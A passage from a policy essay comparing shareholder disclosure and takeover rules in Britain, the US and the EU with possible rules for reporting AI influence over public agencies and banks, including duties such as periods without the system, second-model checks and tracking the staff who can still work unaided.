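A percentage may still work for one form of AI influence. Pistillo and colleagues suggest reporting how much computing power AI agents can use for experiments without asking anyone. In a ministry or bank, the nearest equivalent is how much money agents can commit without approval. If agents in a department with a budget of £200 million may commit up to £8 million a year this way, they control 4% of the budget. The department sets the limits, and the figure changes only when someone grants a new permission, so the department would know on which day it passed 5%. The figure would also include money the agents were allowed to commit but hadn't, as the corporate rule counts shares whose owner has never voted.

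The department could try to stay under the threshold by giving ten agents £1 million each and reporting them separately. Pistillo and colleagues would count agents together if the agents can coordinate, which is simpler than proving a common purpose. A spending total would still miss an AI system that only gives advice, since such a system can influence how people spend the entire £200 million without having authority to spend any of it.

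## Deciding what follows disclosure

An accurate, timely report changes nothing unless somebody acts on it. Schedule 13D readers include shareholders, rival bidders and directors, who have money or a job at stake and know how they can respond. Readers of a report on AI influence would usually have less to gain and fewer ways to respond, so a disclosure rule would also have to create some of the responses.

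### What happens after a stake filing

After disclosure, the share price usually moves first. The SEC's *Supplemental data and analysis on certain economic effects of proposed amendments* (2023) summarises studies of Schedule 13D filings, most of which were made by activist hedge funds. Prices typically rose by about 5–8% around the filing and, on average, did not fall back over the next two to five years. One study found a rise of about 9% for the smallest third of companies and 2–3% for the rest. Researchers disagree about whether activists improve companies or just pick ones that were about to recover, but a shareholder who sold the day before the filing missed the gain either way.

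Nobody has to organise this response. A trader who reads the filing quickly can profit by buying, and shareholders who never read it see its effect in the price. The investor has usually finished buying by the time of the filing, so the filing matters mostly for the contest that follows. The SEC looked at filings from 2011 to 2021 that probably came from activists and found that about 80% of the investors had bought their whole reported stake within five business days of passing 5%.

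Another company may join that contest with its own bid. The directors may also adopt a poison pill, which lets every shareholder except the buyer purchase new shares at a steep discount if the buyer's stake passes a set level. Suppose a buyer holds 15 million of a company's 100 million shares, and the other shareholders each buy one new share for every share they own. The company then has 185 million shares, and the buyer's stake falls from 15% to about 8%. The threat of this dilution normally makes a buyer stop below the set level.

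British directors have less freedom. Slaughter and May's *A Guide to Takeovers in the United Kingdom* (2026) explains that they must not frustrate an offer without the shareholders' consent. To protect shareholders, the law also requires a buyer who reaches 30% of the votes to offer to buy all the remaining shares. The offer must be in cash, or include a cash alternative, at no less than the highest price the buyer paid in the previous twelve months.

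If a buyer acquires 30 million of a company's 100 million shares at prices between £4 and £5, it must offer £5 for each of the other 70 million, which could cost £350 million. The offer fails unless it leaves the buyer with more than half of the votes. The European Union's *Directive 2004/25/EC on takeover bids* (2004) requires a similar rule in every member state but lets each state choose the percentage of votes that triggers the offer.

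The mandatory bid lets the remaining shareholders sell at the highest price the buyer has recently paid. It does nothing for those who already sold at £4. A buyer can also avoid it by stopping at 29.9%, although that stake would outvote all the other shareholders if only 40% of their shares were voted. Still, reaching 30% is enough to trigger the duty to bid, so the regulator doesn't have to prove that the buyer controls the company or means it harm.

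### No price, no exit and no meeting

A public agency that reports relying heavily on AI has no share price to react to the news. A listed company does, but its price could easily rise instead of fall. Investors who read that AI now makes most of a bank's lending decisions may expect lower wage costs and buy the shares. The share price doesn't measure the influence that the bank's staff and customers lose.

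Without a price, few people would profit from reading the reports. Some journalists, trade unions and lawyers for rejected applicants would read them anyway. A rule could also require someone to respond, for example by making a parliamentary committee or the company's board publish a written answer within thirty days.

The public also can't sell its stake and leave, as shareholders can. Someone applying for a residence permit has to deal with the one agency that issues it. A bank's customers can switch banks, though the new bank may use the same model. There is no fair price to pay the public either, because the price in a mandatory bid is based on what the buyer paid for shares, and nobody bought the influence that an AI system has over an agency.

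The closest equivalent to an exit may be a right to have an official decide the case without AI. This would help applicants who distrust the system, but it would protect the agency much less. Suppose a tenth of applicants used the right at the imaginary agency, which has ten officials and receives 1,000 applications a year. Each official would decide only ten cases a year without AI, which may be too few to maintain their skills.

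Timing is different too. Shares give their owner control only when somebody votes them, usually at a meeting whose date everyone knows, so opponents have time to organise. AI influence takes effect with every decision. In the imaginary agency, 480 outcomes a year would change if the system gave the opposite advice, or about two every working day. If readers took two weeks to respond to a report, the agency would make about nineteen more such decisions in the meantime.

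### Who could take the work back

A rival bidder wants to run the company in the first buyer's place, but a competitor that reads about a bank's use of AI is more likely to copy it, since the competitor faces the same pressure to cut costs. Even within the bank, the people who would have to take the work back from the AI may have lost the skill or left.

Rival AI suppliers would have a reason to respond, because they could see from the report which organisations might want an alternative. That could make an organisation less dependent on one supplier without making it less dependent on AI. The British competition regulator's review of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI shows the difference. Vaithyanathan (2026), in *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure*, explains that the regulator found Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI but did not control it, partly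 because OpenAI had found other investors and other sources of computing power. OpenAI then relied less on Microsoft, but it still needed enormous amounts of computing power from some supplier.

Outside regulators may not be independent enough to help. The European Union requires its members' takeover authorities to be independent of everyone involved in a bid. But an authority that oversees AI influence may use AI to read thousands of reports and logs, and its model may be the same one the reporting organisations use. If the model can't detect a bias in its own advice, it will probably miss that bias in the reports. This is a practical version of a worry Kulveit and colleagues describe, that institutions can't check one another if they are all changing in the same way.

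Regulators could have people do some of the checking. An inspector who reads 300 randomly chosen cases and finds no problem can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all cases have one. This assumes that the inspector would recognise a problem, so the authority would have to keep some staff who still decide such cases themselves.

There are also good reasons to be less pessimistic. An agency can end a software contract, whereas a company can't dismiss its largest shareholder. Institutions also differ in how exposed they are to competitive pressure. A passport office won't lose customers to a competitor if it works more slowly, and a court may be legally required to have a judge decide. These differences allow some institutions to act even if competition makes it hard for others, but they don't guarantee that any will.

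### Neutrality about who wins

The Takeover Panel, which writes and enforces the British takeover rules, says the rules are meant neither to help takeovers nor to hinder them. Shareholders decide whether a bid is a good deal. If they all sell to a buyer who then ruins the company, the rules have still worked, provided the buyer treated them equally and gave them enough time and information.

A rule on AI influence would normally have its own aim, to keep people in charge, and informed consent might not be enough to achieve it. The users in Anthropic's study tended to approve of conversations that risked weakening their judgment, and an agency's staff and applicants might likewise be pleased with a system that gradually took over the agency's decisions.

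Parliament could stay neutral by requiring disclosure, letting each institution's leaders or voters decide how much to delegate to AI, and accepting the result. The case for neutrality is much stronger when the delegation is easy to reverse. Shareholders who accept a bid give up only their own shares and are paid for them, but voters who hand an agency's work to AI may also be deciding for later voters, who could find that nobody is left to take the work back.

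Other British laws do let public authorities decide whether a deal can go ahead. Slaughter and May describe how ministers can intervene in acquisitions that might harm national security, and how the Competition and Markets Authority can block a merger that would substantially reduce competition. These laws are closer to what a rule on AI influence would need, because they protect people who own no shares in either company.

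The takeover rules stop directors from blocking a bid on their own, presumably because directors may care more about their jobs than about the shareholders. Officials who oppose an AI system could have the same motive, so giving them a veto would be a poor way to keep the public in charge. It would be better to require fixed steps whose results outsiders can examine.

### Duties that a report could trigger

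As with the 30% rule, an organisation that passed a set level would have to take a specific step, whether or not anyone had shown that it was in trouble. It might have to work without the system for a while, get a second opinion or reserve some decisions for people.

#### A period without the system

An agency could switch off its AI system for two weeks a year and handle everything by hand. In the imaginary agency, this would affect about 31 of the 800 applications on which officials consult the system. The agency would learn whether its staff can still do the work, how much longer they take and how often their decisions differ. It would also be better prepared for an outage or a dispute with its supplier.

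Delays and mistakes during the two-week test affect the people who apply then. That is acceptable for a delayed permit but not for a missed tumour, so a hospital should test its staff on old scans instead. An organisation could also pass by hiring temporary workers for the two weeks, without keeping any skills itself, so the report should say who did the work.

Competition law contains a stronger version of this duty. While the Competition and Markets Authority investigates a merger, it can order the two companies to stay separate, which makes the merger easier to undo. A regulator could similarly require an agency to keep its old procedures, and enough staff to run them, for the first year it uses a new AI system.

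#### A second model's opinion

An agency could have another model read the same files and send every disagreement to an official. How much this helps depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose each gives wrong advice on 5% of the agency's 800 consultations, or 40 cases:

| | The models' mistakes are unrelated | The models share 32 of their 40 mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice that the second model contradicts | 38 | 8 |
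| Correct advice that the second model contradicts | 38 | 8 |
| Cases sent to an official | 76 | 16 |

If the models share most of their mistakes, the check catches only 8 of the 40 wrong answers. It also looks more reassuring, because the models disagree on only 2% of cases instead of nearly 10%. A rule should therefore require the agency to test both models on cases with known answers before relying on their agreement. Even a good second model is a check only on the first model and does not preserve the officials' own ability to decide.

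#### Decisions for people alone

A report could also lead to a specific kind of decision, such as refusing asylum or cutting off a benefit, being added to the list of those that only people may authorise. Requiring a signature would not be enough, since an official who approves a recommendation may add very little. The requirement would mean more if officials had to record their own decision before seeing any advice.

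#### The evidence so far

The evidence that such duties work is indirect. The executive pay screen that ISS used shows that a number can trigger a closer look that changes the advice, but it doesn't show that the advice improved.

The mammogram experiment gives some reason to keep experienced people, because they resisted the system's wrong suggestions better than inexperienced people did. But even the experienced people failed to do so more than half the time, and the experiment didn't test whether regular practice without AI would have helped them.

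The threat of a response may also change behaviour. Gantchev and colleagues, whose study the SEC memo cites, looked at companies that activists had not yet targeted. Among those facing a high threat of a campaign, a further increase in the threat was associated with better operating results and a 2.4% rise in the share price. An agency might similarly keep its staff in practice to avoid failing a test in public. But those companies' managers feared losing their jobs, while the head of an agency that fails a test may have little to fear.

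New York City's hiring-tool law largely let employers decide for themselves whether its duties applied to them. If organisations have that discretion over a duty, few may carry it out.

Lawmakers could collect better evidence by phasing the duties in. If 2,000 agencies use the same model, lawmakers could choose 1,000 at random to start two years before the rest, then test staff in both groups on the same closed cases without AI.

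### The right to ask who is behind the shares

Section 793 of the *Companies Act 2006* lets a public company in Britain ask who has an interest in its shares without waiting for a large shareholder to report. The company can write to anyone it knows or reasonably believes has an interest, or had one in the past three years, and that person must describe it. If the company asks, they must also say, as far as they know, who else has an interest in the same shares and whether any agreement covers how those people vote. The company can require someone who has given up their interest to name whoever took it over. It can therefore trace a chain of nominees by writing to each person named.

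Anyone who ignores the letter, or who knowingly or recklessly gives a false answer, can go to prison for up to two years. People who ignore a frivolous or vexatious request have a defence. The company can also ask a court to freeze the shares. Under the *Companies Act 2006*, nobody can then vote or transfer the frozen shares, and the company pays no dividends on them. The court can lift the freeze completely only if the facts have been disclosed and nobody has gained an unfair advantage from the delay, or if it approves a sale of the shares. An investor who stays silent to gain an advantage therefore can't count on ending the freeze with a late answer.

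The power seems to work well. *Section 793* (Pegers, 2026) reports that most companies can identify close to 99% of their holders this way and rarely use the sanctions. Pegers works for a firm that sells this service, so the figure may be too high. Answers can take up to ten days and give only a snapshot. In France and Germany, banks and brokers charge for answering similar requests, which can add thousands of euros to the cost of an exercise, and many European companies now ask less often.

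The power is also open to abuse. Many companies' own rules let the board suspend votes without going to court. In 2013 the board of JKX, an oil and gas company, did this to two shareholders six days before a meeting at which one of them was campaigning against the re-election of directors. The board had reasonable cause to believe that the shareholders were hiding an agreement. In *Eclairs Group Ltd v JKX Oil & Gas plc* (2015), the UK Supreme Court nevertheless held the suspension invalid, because four of the six directors had cared only about its effect on the meeting. A board may use the power to get answers, to protect shareholders from deciding in ignorance or to punish silence, but not to win a vote.

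### A right to ask what AI was used for

A similar power could let an organisation ask its suppliers and staff what they had used AI for. For example, a health ministry might receive a consultant's report recommending that it close twelve hospitals. The ministry could ask whether AI had chosen the options, analysed the figures or drafted the text and, if so, which model and version had been used and with what instructions. If the consultant had used another firm's software, the ministry could ask that firm whose model the software used.

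Such questions would fill some of the gaps in usage logs by covering work that staff did on private accounts and work that suppliers did before the ministry was involved. They would not uncover a bias that the supplier didn't know about. Staff might also lie if they feared punishment for using an unapproved chatbot, so only a false answer should carry a penalty. Suppliers should have to answer free of charge, given what happened in France and Germany.

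The sanction needs more changes. Freezing the shares of an investor who doesn't answer barely disrupts the company, because the other shareholders can still vote. Switching off a system that an agency consults on 80% of its applications could stop the agency's work. The agency could instead withhold payment or exclude the supplier from new contracts. The ministry could refuse to rely on a one-off document, such as the hospital report, until the consultant answered.

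The JKX case suggests another safeguard. A minister could use the power selectively, questioning every report that opposed the closures and none that supported them. A rule could limit this by requiring ministers to ask the same questions about every report on a decision. A minister might also never ask because they would rather not know, so an auditor or regulator should be able to ask too.

### Warnings that come too late

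All these responses work only if there is still time to use them. Porsche's announcement about its Volkswagen stake was of little use to short sellers, because hardly any shares were left for them to buy. A report on AI influence could also be accurate but come too late. Vaithyanathan sees a similar pattern in the ownership of AI companies, where each investment or supply deal stays below the level that counts as control, and regulators tend to act only once the companies depend on one another.

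The objection is right about any rule that waits for proof of lost control. But an organisation seldom loses the ability to reverse all at once. Suppose an agency needs ten officials who can decide cases without AI, and each official who still can is able to train one newcomer a year:

| Officials who can still work without AI | Years until the agency has ten |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 |
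| 1 | 4 |
| 0 | Never, without outside help |

The agency may hardly notice losing its first five skilled officials, because it could replace them in a year. Losing the last one is far more serious. The agency's AI influence figure might stay the same throughout, so the number of people who can still do the job would be a better warning. The agency would have to test them, since neither it nor they can be sure of their skills until they try to do the work.

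A rule could therefore start with light duties and add more demanding ones later. Any organisation that used AI for a named kind of decision might have to list the people who could make that decision unaided. Only organisations whose list had become short would have to run without the system for two weeks. This would also limit a problem Vaithyanathan points out in merger law, where a test broad enough to catch scattered influence also catches ordinary investment.

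A warning that comes too late for one agency may still be useful to others. They can see what went wrong, and they may be able to lend that agency staff, but only if they haven't all delegated the same work at the same time. If 2,000 agencies adopt one model in the same year, each may expect to borrow skilled officials from the rest, so a regulator should also track how many such officials remain across all the agencies.
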